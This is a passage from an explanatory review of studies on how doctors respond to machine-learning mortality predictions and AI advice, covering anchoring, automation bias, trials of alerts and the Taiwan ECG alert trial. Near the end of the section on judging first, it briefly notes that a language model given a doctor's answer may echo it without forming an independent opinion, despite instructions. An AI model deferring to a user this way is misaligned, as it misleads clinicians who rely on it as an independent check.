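REVEAL-HF and MARS-ED do not show whether doctors disbelieved the predictions or believed them and did nothing. To tell which, researchers have to record the doctor's forecast as well as her decision. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) did this with 51 American oncologists. The study was by largely the same team that tested default referrals in Tennessee.

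Each oncologist read descriptions of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, one with a good prognosis, one intermediate and one poor. For each patient, the oncologist estimated life expectancy in months and said whether to refer the patient to palliative care and whether to discuss advance care planning. The oncologist then read the same description with one added sentence giving a hypothetical machine-learning model's prediction, and answered again.

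That sentence took one of three forms. An absolute prediction gave a range, such as 18 to 24 months. A relative prediction rated the patient's prognosis against those of the oncologist's other patients, for example as poor. The third form gave both. Each oncologist saw all three forms, one per patient, in random order. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a benchmark they had adapted from a published lung cancer index.

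| Prediction the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates of life expectancy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 54.9% |
| Relative only | 56.8% |
| Absolute only | 82.3% |
| Absolute and relative | 88.2% |

Part of the large difference between absolute and relative predictions came from the study's design, because the researchers centred the model's range on the benchmark. For the patient with a benchmark of 21 months, the model's range was 18 to 24 months, and anything from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. An oncologist who copied the model's range would have been accurate every time, while one who saw only "poor prognosis" had no months to copy. The result shows that many oncologists accepted a number when they were shown one, but not that absolute predictions make them better forecasters in general.

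Yet they barely changed their decisions. After seeing the prediction, they changed two of 153 answers on advance care planning (1.3%) and one of 153 on palliative care (0.7%).

There was less room for change than this suggests. For the patient with the poor prognosis, 94.1% of the oncologists had already chosen palliative care and 98% had already chosen advance care planning, so almost none could add either. For the patient with the good prognosis, only 43.1% had chosen palliative care, but a prediction that she would live for years gave the others no reason to add it. The intermediate patient was the best test, but only about 14 of the 51 oncologists had not already chosen palliative care for that patient, and 14 people responding to one case are a small basis for a general claim about doctors.

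The answers also described better care than patients get in practice. Parikh and colleagues note that about 40% of patients with advanced cancer die without either palliative care or advance care planning, and they suspect the oncologists gave better answers because they knew researchers were watching. Over half of the 51 oncologists were professional contacts of the lead investigator. The survey had no questions about chemotherapy, although an estimate wrong by a year could easily affect whether a patient near the end of life gets more of it.

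A 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Chen, Tong and Deng also found that surgeons made better forecasts with a machine-learning tool. Twelve surgical oncologists each assessed 166 past cases of colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, once with the tool and once without, five weeks apart. The tool raised their AUC for predicting death within three years by 0.091, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.181. With the tool, the surgeons also took about half a minute less per case and felt more confident. Early- and mid-career surgeons gained the most.

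*A Multi-Reader Multi-Case Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Performance Improvement*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration, lists measures of accuracy, agreement between readers, confidence and time, none of which is a treatment choice. The tool is meant to support "tailored treatment strategies", but the surgeons were judging old cases of patients who had surgery on the bowel and liver in one operation, so their decisions could not affect those patients. Greater confidence might make a surgeon more willing to act on a forecast or less inclined to question it, but which of these happens can't be determined from this study.

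Showing doctors a model's prediction doesn't always improve their own forecasts. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which machine-learning assistance did not make clinicians better at predicting complications after surgery. In such a case, the prediction has failed to influence care before doctors consider treatment.

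### Whether the doctors already knew

One innocent explanation for the null results is that the doctors already knew their patients' prognoses. An experienced cardiologist may not need software to see that a breathless man of 90 with failing kidneys is close to death.

REVEAL-HF gives this some support. AJMC reports that palliative referrals rose with predicted risk, and rose similarly whether or not doctors saw the score. Doctors who never saw a score were evidently identifying many of the same patients. Before seeing any prediction, the oncologists in Parikh's study also recommended palliative care more than twice as often for the patient with a poor prognosis as for the one with a good prognosis.

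But doctors who know roughly which patients are sickest can still make inaccurate estimates. Only 54.9% of the oncologists' first estimates were within a third of the benchmark. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) compared 74 oncologists with a model in predicting death within three months for 2,041 patients whose cancer had spread. The model did better overall, and clearly so for breast and gastrointestinal cancers, but not for lung cancer.

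This explanation fits MARS-ED even less well. Doctors said the score was higher than they had expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, about 330 patients in total, yet only one plan changed.

Clinicians don't always dismiss algorithms, although these doctors may have dismissed predictions that surprised them. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* found that clinicians gave more weight to advice from a prognostic algorithm than to advice from another clinician. Together with Parikh's result, this suggests that a doctor can accept a new prognosis without changing her treatment plan, and that the difficulty lies in getting from the estimate to a decision.

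### No obvious action to take

A changed estimate alters a decision only if it crosses a threshold. Suppose a doctor would refer the 78-year-old woman to palliative care if her risk were above 40%. Even if the software doubles the doctor's estimate from 15% to 30%, the right decision is still not to refer her. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the oncologists in their study may have reasoned this way, or may have felt they lacked the time or staff for more referrals.

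For many patients in REVEAL-HF, a higher predicted risk would not have made an additional drug appropriate. Doctors use defibrillators and most of the standard heart failure drugs mainly for patients with a low ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Only about 23% of patients in the trial had an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

In intensive care, the problem is more often uncertainty about what a poor prognosis implies. *Time-Limited Trials* notes that clinicians and families may understand the prognosis, discuss the risks and benefits, and still be unsure whether to continue aggressive treatment. In most units, they then continue it by default. The paper also reports a hypothesis that SUPPORT failed because it did not try to change doctors' behaviour in several ways at once.

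This explanation fits the results better than the idea that doctors ignore software on principle, but it is less reassuring. If doctors leave treatment unchanged because a prognosis doesn't suggest an action, a tool that does suggest one may have much more influence, as the default referrals in Tennessee did. Even a prognosis alone could matter when a doctor is undecided, for instance about whether to offer a frail patient another round of chemotherapy.

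Ahmad told the conference that many clinicians may pay little or no attention to alerts in the record system, according to The Hospitalist. If so, REVEAL-HF partly measured how doctors respond to pop-up messages. Inattention to alerts could not have affected MARS-ED, where a researcher presented the score in person.

### Changes the trials could have missed

The figure of 1 in 644 comes from asking doctors whether they wanted to change the plan because of the score, so it can include only influence they noticed. Anchoring often goes unnoticed. A doctor might see a high score, feel a little more worried, keep the patient in hospital an extra night, and honestly say the plan was her own. She might also change her mind the next morning, after the researcher had recorded her answer.

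Comparing admissions with the control group should catch some changes that doctors don't report. MARS-ED found similar admission rates in both groups. But 62.5% of the patients went into hospital, and with about 650 patients in each group, chance could produce a difference of up to about five percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed an effect of 3 extra admissions per 100 patients, which is many times the rate doctors reported.

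Deaths are an even less sensitive measure. The table gives 95% ranges, calculated from the published counts and percentages with a standard formula. They show roughly which true differences would be compatible with each result.

| Trial and outcome | With the score | Without it | Compatible difference per 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVEAL-HF, readmission or death | 38.9% | 39.3% | 3.8 fewer to 3.0 more |
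| REVEAL-HF, death within a year | 27.1% | 26.1% | 2.1 fewer to 4.1 more |
| MARS-ED, death within 31 days | 7.0% | 6.8% | 2.6 fewer to 2.9 more |

REVEAL-HF can't rule out that showing doctors a prognosis prevented two deaths per 100 patients, which would be an excellent result for software, or that it caused four, which would be a disaster. AJMC quotes the trial's investigators cautioning that the information may have helped a subset of patients too small for the trial to detect. By the same reasoning, it may have harmed a subset that small.

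Large changes in the treatment of a few patients are especially easy to miss in an average. Suppose the alert had led doctors to withhold treatment from 16 of the 1,590 patients, or 1%, and 8 of them had died who would otherwise have lived. Deaths in the alert group would have risen by half a percentage point, which is well inside the range in the table, so the average could not have revealed the harm. Nobody has evidence that this happened, and the referral figures, if anything, suggest that doctors did not give up on the patients with high scores.

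A trial large enough to detect such a small effect on deaths would be impractical. In the earlier invented example, a score prevents 3 deaths per 1,000 patients. If 26% of patients would die without the score, a trial would need about 335,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Researchers studying an influence this small have to measure doctors' decisions directly, preferably those that could do serious harm.

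### What the null results establish

The studies rule out large average effects from showing doctors a score alone in the settings they examined. If the alerts in REVEAL-HF had raised or lowered the one-year death rate by 10 percentage points, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. In MARS-ED, doctors recognised a change in 1 of 644 treatment plans, so the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 0.9%, or 9 patients in every 1,000. Even at that rate, if each change raised or lowered the patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, these changes would cause or prevent about one death per 1,000 patients.

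RISKINDEX ranked patients better than the doctors did, and the predictions in Parikh's experiment changed the oncologists' estimates, but neither made much difference to the decisions that the researchers recorded. These results are strong evidence against the assumption that a better forecast is enough to improve care. A high AUC, or evidence that doctors forecast more accurately with a tool, does not show that any patient will be treated differently.

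Each null result applies to how the score was displayed as well as to the model that produced it. REVEAL-HF showed doctors a percentage with no advice, and MARS-ED showed them a score after they had made their plan. If a hospital displayed either model's score at the top of the record before the doctor had seen the patient, or attached a default referral to it, the null result would no longer be good evidence that the score had little influence on treatment.

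## Whether doctors catch wrong predictions

A supervising doctor protects patients only if she follows wrong predictions less often than right ones. In experiments with advice the researchers knew was wrong, doctors rejected most dangerous drug doses but accepted many plausible errors. When hospital doctors reviewed real predictions of death, their judgement barely distinguished patients who died from those who lived.

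### How a number changes a judgement

Suppose that, without the program, the doctor of the 78-year-old woman with heart failure would put her risk of dying within a year at 15%. But the doctor sees the program's estimate of 30% first. She thinks of reasons why the patient might do better, such as her good appetite and the daughter who manages her tablets, and lowers the figure, but only to 24%. This is an example of anchoring, because the doctor weighed the evidence but started from the program's number and adjusted it too little.

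With automation bias, the doctor would accept the 30% without thinking about the appetite or the daughter, or checking whether the program had used last week's blood results. This bias depends on her trust in the computer, whereas anchoring can come from any number, including a colleague's guess or her own first impression. If she writes down her own estimate first, the program's number can't be her starting point, but she may still replace her estimate with the program's without checking anything.

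*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two errors that automation bias causes. An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the system didn't flag. A prognostic tool can cause either. A doctor might stop a treatment that was working because the tool overestimated the patient's risk of death, or skip a visit the patient needed because it underestimated that risk.

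Checking a prediction takes attention, which doctors are often short of. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people were especially likely to skip their own check when they had a lot to think about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably.

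Researchers can measure how far advice moves someone with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the woman's doctor first writes down 15%, then sees 30% and settles on 24%, the weight is (24 − 15) / (30 − 15) = 0.6. The weight is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it completely.

A weight of 0.6 isn't a mistake in itself. If the program forecasts much better than the doctor, she may have moved too little. But suppose the program had used an old kidney test, and a correct calculation would have given 12%. Her first estimate was then 3 points too high, and her final one was 12 points too high. To detect bias, researchers have to compare the weight doctors give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice. They can't calculate this weight for a doctor who saw the program's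 number before making her own estimate, so in that case they have to compare groups of doctors who saw different advice.

### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians who could see how every patient fared would notice that an AI's classification of those patients was wrong. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and asked them to imagine treating a fictitious rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a fictitious drug still under development.

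Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time and in random order. The AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each class, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

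The labels had no bearing on patients' chances of recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, and the researchers took the difference of 50 points as the correct rating. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and measure | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
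| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels changed the treatment rate by 34 percentage points in the first experiment and 42 in the second. In the first, physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. Their ratings also differed by about 20 points between labels in both experiments, although they had just seen 60 outcomes that didn't support any difference. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public, so medical training doesn't seem to have protected the physicians much.

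Physicians who liked AI, or who thought this AI was reliable, were not measurably more influenced by the labels, although the researchers had expected them to be. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors who are sceptical of AI will catch its errors.

### How selective treatment hides the error

Suppose a physician in the first experiment had trusted the labels completely and given the drug to every "highly sensitive" patient and no others. About 21 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 6 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, so the labels would have looked excellent. She would never have seen how a "less sensitive" patient did on the drug, which was the only evidence that could have shown her the labels were wrong.

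Real participants treated some patients of each class, so they had more evidence. The table shows the numbers an average physician would have seen, calculated from the treatment rates and the programmed chances of recovery.

| Experiment and label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: highly sensitive | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
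| 1: less sensitive | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| 2: highly sensitive | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 2: less sensitive | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

A physician who remembered successes would have recalled about 19 recoveries after treatment under one label and 12 under the other, which seems to confirm the AI's classification. She had to compare proportions to notice the error, since 70% of treated patients recovered under each label. In the second experiment, about 13 of the 19 "less sensitive" patients she left untreated recovered anyway, which could have shown her that the drug was useless. Yet the average rating for that class was 47, so the physicians made poor use of the information they had.

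Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it as more effective, especially for patients labelled less sensitive. This fits the researchers' explanation that frequent treatment combined with frequent recovery creates an illusion of cause and effect. But the correlation doesn't prove it, because physicians who thought the drug was working would also have used it more.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians had no medical history, test results or knowledge of the disease to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Following the label may have been sensible at first, since doctors are usually right to trust established classifications. This reasoning justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

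The experiments also had no group that treated patients without labels. People overrate useless treatments even without AI when most patients recover anyway, so the labels can't fully explain the ratings of 67.6 and 47.2 for a useless drug, though they could explain the gap between the two. The labels also described sensitivity to a drug, which is a claim about the effect of treatment, not a prognosis. A doctor using a prognostic tool would know far more about her patient than these physicians did, but she would wait months for an outcome that they saw within seconds.

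### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Doctors did much better when they knew the disease and the advice was extreme. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation, chose the doses again, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

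The researchers had made up all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were far too high or far too low. One unsafe recommendation was to greatly increase the dose of the pressure-raising drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If asking for a senior colleague's opinion counts as catching the error, the first figure rises to 92%. The nurse then followed a script to try to argue the doctors out of their decisions, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

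This is the best result for supervision in any of these experiments, though the conditions favoured it. The doctors gave their own doses first, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had tested the AI on patients in real time. The team also meant the errors to be recognisable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports 93% agreement in the ratings of safe and unsafe when the team piloted the cases on other doctors. Festor and colleagues warn that their definition of unsafe may have made doctors look better at stopping errors than they would be in practice.

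Doctors also stopped 29% of safe recommendations. Under the condition given earlier, a doctor who corrects 83% of wrong outputs and overrides 29% of right ones reduces errors only if more than about 26% of outputs are wrong. This overstates the harm of overriding safe recommendations, because a doctor who rejects a safe dose may choose another safe dose. Still, much of a high catch rate can come from general suspicion of the recommendations.

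The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, which is less reassuring. Suppose, hypothetically, that a doctor first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour and gives the advice a weight of 0.2, meaning she moves a fifth of the way toward it. Safe advice of 140 ml would move her to 108 ml, while unsafe advice of 500 ml would move her to 180 ml, nearly double her first choice even though she refused the recommended dose.

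Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, recorded 37% more looks at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. The doctors did not look back at the monitor or the chart any more often when a recommendation was unsafe. They seem to have recognised bad doses from what they already knew, without rechecking the patient's data. That works for an absurd dose, but it would work less well for a predicted risk of 30% that should have been 12%.

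Doctors can also improve on advice that is weak but not absurd. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice and 42.9% for physicians who got a less prescriptive kind of advice.

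The researchers think the weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. If so, even wrong advice can be useful, which anchoring alone would not predict. But the 31.8% is the figure for the software alone, so comparing it with 56.3% shows that physicians were good at departing from the advice, not whether they would have done better without it.

Evidence from ordinary prescribing suggests that doctors can also miss an AI's mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied how machine-learning recommendations influence clinicians' choice of antidepressants. Vinas and colleagues cite the study among evidence that people correct too few of an AI's mistakes. When a psychiatrist is choosing between two reasonable antidepressants, a wrong recommendation is harder to notice than a tenfold overdose.

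### Errors that look plausible

Experiments of this kind are more common in diagnosis, because researchers know the right answer. In one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites this experiment among the evidence that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong.

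In a more recent experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated the benefits of advice from its harms. They built CORA, a tool that looks up medical texts and answers questions with citations, and tested doctors with a version that ran on the language model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources and could change their own.

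The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). The physicians were far from following CORA blindly, but in about a third of these cases they gave up a correct answer they had already committed to.

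In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, AI advice did slightly more harm than good by one measure. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI help, the expert followed the AI across a threshold of 25%. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced an accurate judgement with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. Those 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and so could not have misled the expert, which means the rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher.

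*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5 and 37.2% of the time without them. They rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. But GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so there can't have been many cases in which the clinician was right and the model wrong. The low number of harmful changes could mean that clinicians resisted bad suggestions or that they seldom saw one.

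A wrong prognosis is probably harder to catch than any of these errors. A radiologist can look at the X-ray again, but the woman's doctor has no image or test that can confirm a 30% risk, and the outcome will come too late to help the patient. The doctor can at most check what went into the prediction, such as whether the program used the right blood results.

### Doctors who discount the computer

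Many doctors give software too little weight, which can look like vigilance. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. For each of six described patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, the physicians estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the chance again. For some physicians the result came from a dipstick test, which they used all the time, and for others from a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers set both to detect 80% of infections and clear 60% of patients without one.

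Physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result, but by 41% less after an AI result. About a third of those who saw the AI result barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result.

Because the accuracy was fixed, the correct change in a physician's estimate could be calculated. A positive result should double the odds of infection, since it occurs in 80% of infected patients and 40% of the others. A negative result should cut the odds to a third, since it occurs in 20% of infected patients and 60% of the others. The table applies this to a physician who initially puts the chance of infection at 50%. Its last two columns are calculated from the average responses in the study.

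| Result | Correct estimate | After a dipstick | After the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians gave dipstick results almost exactly the right weight. They came close to doing the same with positive AI results, but gave negative ones too little weight. After a negative result, physicians with the AI were 15 percentage points less likely than those with the dipstick to drop a plan to prescribe antibiotics, so some patients would have received drugs they didn't need.

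The researchers also showed some physicians both results after explaining that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. The dipstick result therefore added no information, but physicians treated it as new evidence. In low-risk patients, prescribing was almost twice as high when both results were positive as when physicians saw the same AI result alone. A doctor who notices a patient's sunken eyes and then sees a high score from the face-photo model could also count the same evidence twice.

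In another experiment, radiologists gave AI too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists and a model that reads chest X-rays. The model outperformed 78% of the radiologists, measured by AUC, but using it did not make them more accurate on average. His team called this tendency to underweight AI "automation neglect".

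The Danish physicians who ignored the AI did so whether its result was positive or negative, so they were not catching its errors. Ignoring the tool would protect their decisions from wrong predictions only until a hospital persuaded them to trust it.

### Mortality alerts on hospital wards

The most direct evidence about prognosis comes from an American health system that used a deep-learning model to find inpatients at high risk of death. The system alerted hospitalists, the doctors who look after patients on general wards. Each alert was meant to prompt a goals-of-care discussion, a talk with the patient about what they want from treatment. The hospitalist could mark the alert "agree" or "disagree".

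*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analysed 1,830 responses from December 2020 to December 2024 by hospitalists to alerts predicting death. The hospitalists disagreed with 15.7% of the alerts, more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill. A model that uses age and severity has already accounted for these factors, though they are sensible reasons to doubt a prediction of death.

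The researchers compared two ways of narrowing down the alerts. One kept only the alerts the hospitalist agreed with. The other ignored the hospitalist and raised the model's threshold from a 25% risk to 50%. Both had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57 for predicting death within 30 days, barely better than chance. Relying on the hospitalist's agreement caught more of the patients who died, but it wrongly flagged more who lived and was less accurate overall.

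For a yes-or-no judgement, the AUC is the average of the share of deaths the doctor flagged and the share of survivors she cleared. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitalists agreed with the alert for 90% of the patients who died and 80% of those who lived. They would have cleared only 20% of the survivors, so their AUC would be 0.55, the average of 90% and 20%. Their disagreement with the alert would be slightly informative, but nobody could rely on it to remove the model's false alarms.

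The hospitalists shouldn't be judged too harshly, because the model had already picked out the sickest patients, and ranking people within such a group is difficult, as the model's own result shows. They also saw the alert before responding, so their judgments weren't independent of it. Some may have clicked "agree" because they thought a conversation would help the patient, whatever the exact risk.

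Still, their answers predicted patients' care much better than they predicted survival. When the hospitalist agreed, the patient was substantially more likely to have a documented goals-of-care discussion, a palliative care referral or a change in resuscitation status. Doctors who agreed may have been planning these steps anyway, so the preprint can't show that agreement caused them. But if the purpose of supervision is to give the model more influence when it is right, supervision did little to achieve that here.

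### Who judges first

Some evidence supports the proposal that doctors record their own judgement before they see the software's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department of a paper in *Nature Medicine*, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. People deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. This was also true of physicians, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model.

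A trial led from Stanford seems to contradict this. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted the AI first, and the other answered before seeing the AI's opinion. The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

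The two results are compatible, because the Stanford team planted no errors and GPT-4 did well on these cases. Deferring to a tool that is usually right raises the average score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor working alone would disagree with the software in 100 cases, and that the software is right in 80 of them and she is right in the other 20. If she judges first, she might accept 60% of the right advice and reject 70% of the wrong advice, and be correct in 48 + 14 = 62 cases. If she sees the software's answer first, she might accept 80% and reject 40%, and be correct in 64 + 8 = 72. Seeing the answer first can therefore improve her overall accuracy while the number of errors she catches falls from 14 to 8. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would then choose the order in which doctors catch fewer of the software's errors.

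Doctors who make their own judgement before seeing a tool's prediction can still be misled by it. The physicians who used CORA had all written down an answer first, but still gave up a third of their correct answers when the tool was wrong. Judging first can also make doctors disregard good advice, which may be what happened in MARS-ED. A language model that is given the doctor's answer may repeat it instead of providing an independent opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so.

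### Explanations, experience and time

There is only poor evidence that doctors who can see the reasons for a prediction will notice when those reasons are bad, as developers often hope. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the intensive care simulation, doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe.

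Physicians in the CORA study were more likely to accept a wrong answer from CORA when they thought a cited source supported it. When CORA was wrong and the physician judged that none of its sources supported its answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When the physician thought at least one source did, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with supportive-looking sources may have been harder. Physicians who were already coming round to CORA's answer may also have read its sources more generously. But the gap is very wide, and a convincing reference probably does make a wrong answer harder to reject.

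Explanations of a prognosis would probably help even less. A program might list the woman's age, her weak kidneys and her two recent hospital stays as the reasons for her 30%. All of that can be true while the 30% is wrong, and the doctor can't tell from the list how much each item should count.

Experience helps with some errors. In the Columbia study, primary care physicians were as accurate as before when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more and members of the public did much worse. Xuhai "Orson" Xu, who led the study, says that an expert can test an explanation against what she knows, whereas a novice treats it as part of the evidence. But 33 of the 46 physicians who used CORA had at least four years' experience after residency. In the intensive care simulation, senior doctors stopped unsafe doses only slightly more often than junior ones (83% against 79%), a difference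 that could be due to chance. Junior doctors compensated by asking for a second opinion far more often, which works if a senior colleague is available.

Experience may not teach doctors much about prognosis. A dermatologist sees the biopsy result within days and learns from her mistakes, but a hospital doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she discharged, let alone how many of the patients she thought had a 30% risk of dying within a year did die. Training in the use of AI doesn't reliably make up for this. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with such training were still misled by a model's errors.

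Time pressure deserves more study. In the tumour-cell experiment, it did not change the rate of automation bias, which stayed at about 7%, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The intensive care doctors, who did so well, had about seven minutes for each patient and no other patients waiting. On a busy ward, a doctor can accept a mortality score instantly, but checking it means searching the record for what the program missed.

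## Whether predictions tied to an action help patients

Doctors in REVEAL-HF and MARS-ED saw a score and had to decide for themselves what to do about it. In other trials, researchers attached a response to the prediction, such as a request to look at the patient again, a visit from a specialist team, or a prompt to talk about the patient's wishes. Clinicians usually did more when the prediction came with a response, but patients did not always do better. The best evidence that this approach can help patients comes from one large trial in Taiwan.

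### An alert from the electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), by Lin, Liu and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a program that estimates a patient's risk of death from the ECG. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients who were having ECGs for ordinary reasons, such as planned surgery or heart symptoms.

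The program read the ECGs of both groups, but doctors saw its results only for patients in the alert group. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* reports that the program treated scores in the 95th percentile or above as high risk. A high score triggered a message to the attending doctor's phone. The message warned of a high risk of mortality and ended, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions" (Iapoce, 2024, *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*). Doctors got no message about low-risk patients but could look up their results in the record.

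The alert did not name a treatment. Chin Lin, who led the research, said in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023) that his team had asked doctors to take the alert seriously and choose the care themselves. The doctors therefore had the final say, though with a much stronger push to act than a percentage on a screen would give.

The table combines the trial's main results with group sizes from *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, a conference abstract by Lin, Lin and Liu.

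| | Alert group | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 8,001 | 7,964 |
| Died within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Patients with a high-risk ECG | 709 | 688 |
| Died within 90 days | 16.0% | 23.0% |
| Died of heart causes | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The overall hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the trial only just excluded no effect. At the death rate under usual care, the interval corresponds to a reduction of between less than one and about 13 deaths per 1,000 patients. For patients with a high-risk ECG, the ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90).

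The percentages correspond to about 288 deaths in the alert group and 342 under usual care. Among high-risk patients, there were about 113 deaths in the alert group and 158 under usual care. High-risk patients therefore account for about 45 of the 54 fewer deaths, as expected if the alert caused the benefit. If the measured effect is right, the alert prevented one death for every 14 high-risk patients.

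Among the remaining patients, about 2.4% died in the alert group and 2.5% under usual care. Lin regards this as a sign that the system is safe, since a reassuring result could have made doctors less careful. That is a fair point, although the trial could have missed a few extra deaths per 1,000 low-risk patients.

### How far the extra care explains the result

Doctors acted on these alerts. Lin and colleagues report that high-risk patients in the alert group had more intensive care, more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms, more heart ultrasound scans and more tests of the salts in their blood. *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (Hsieh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports higher costs for intensive care and medication in the alert group, though the total cost per patient was similar ($6,204 against $5,803).

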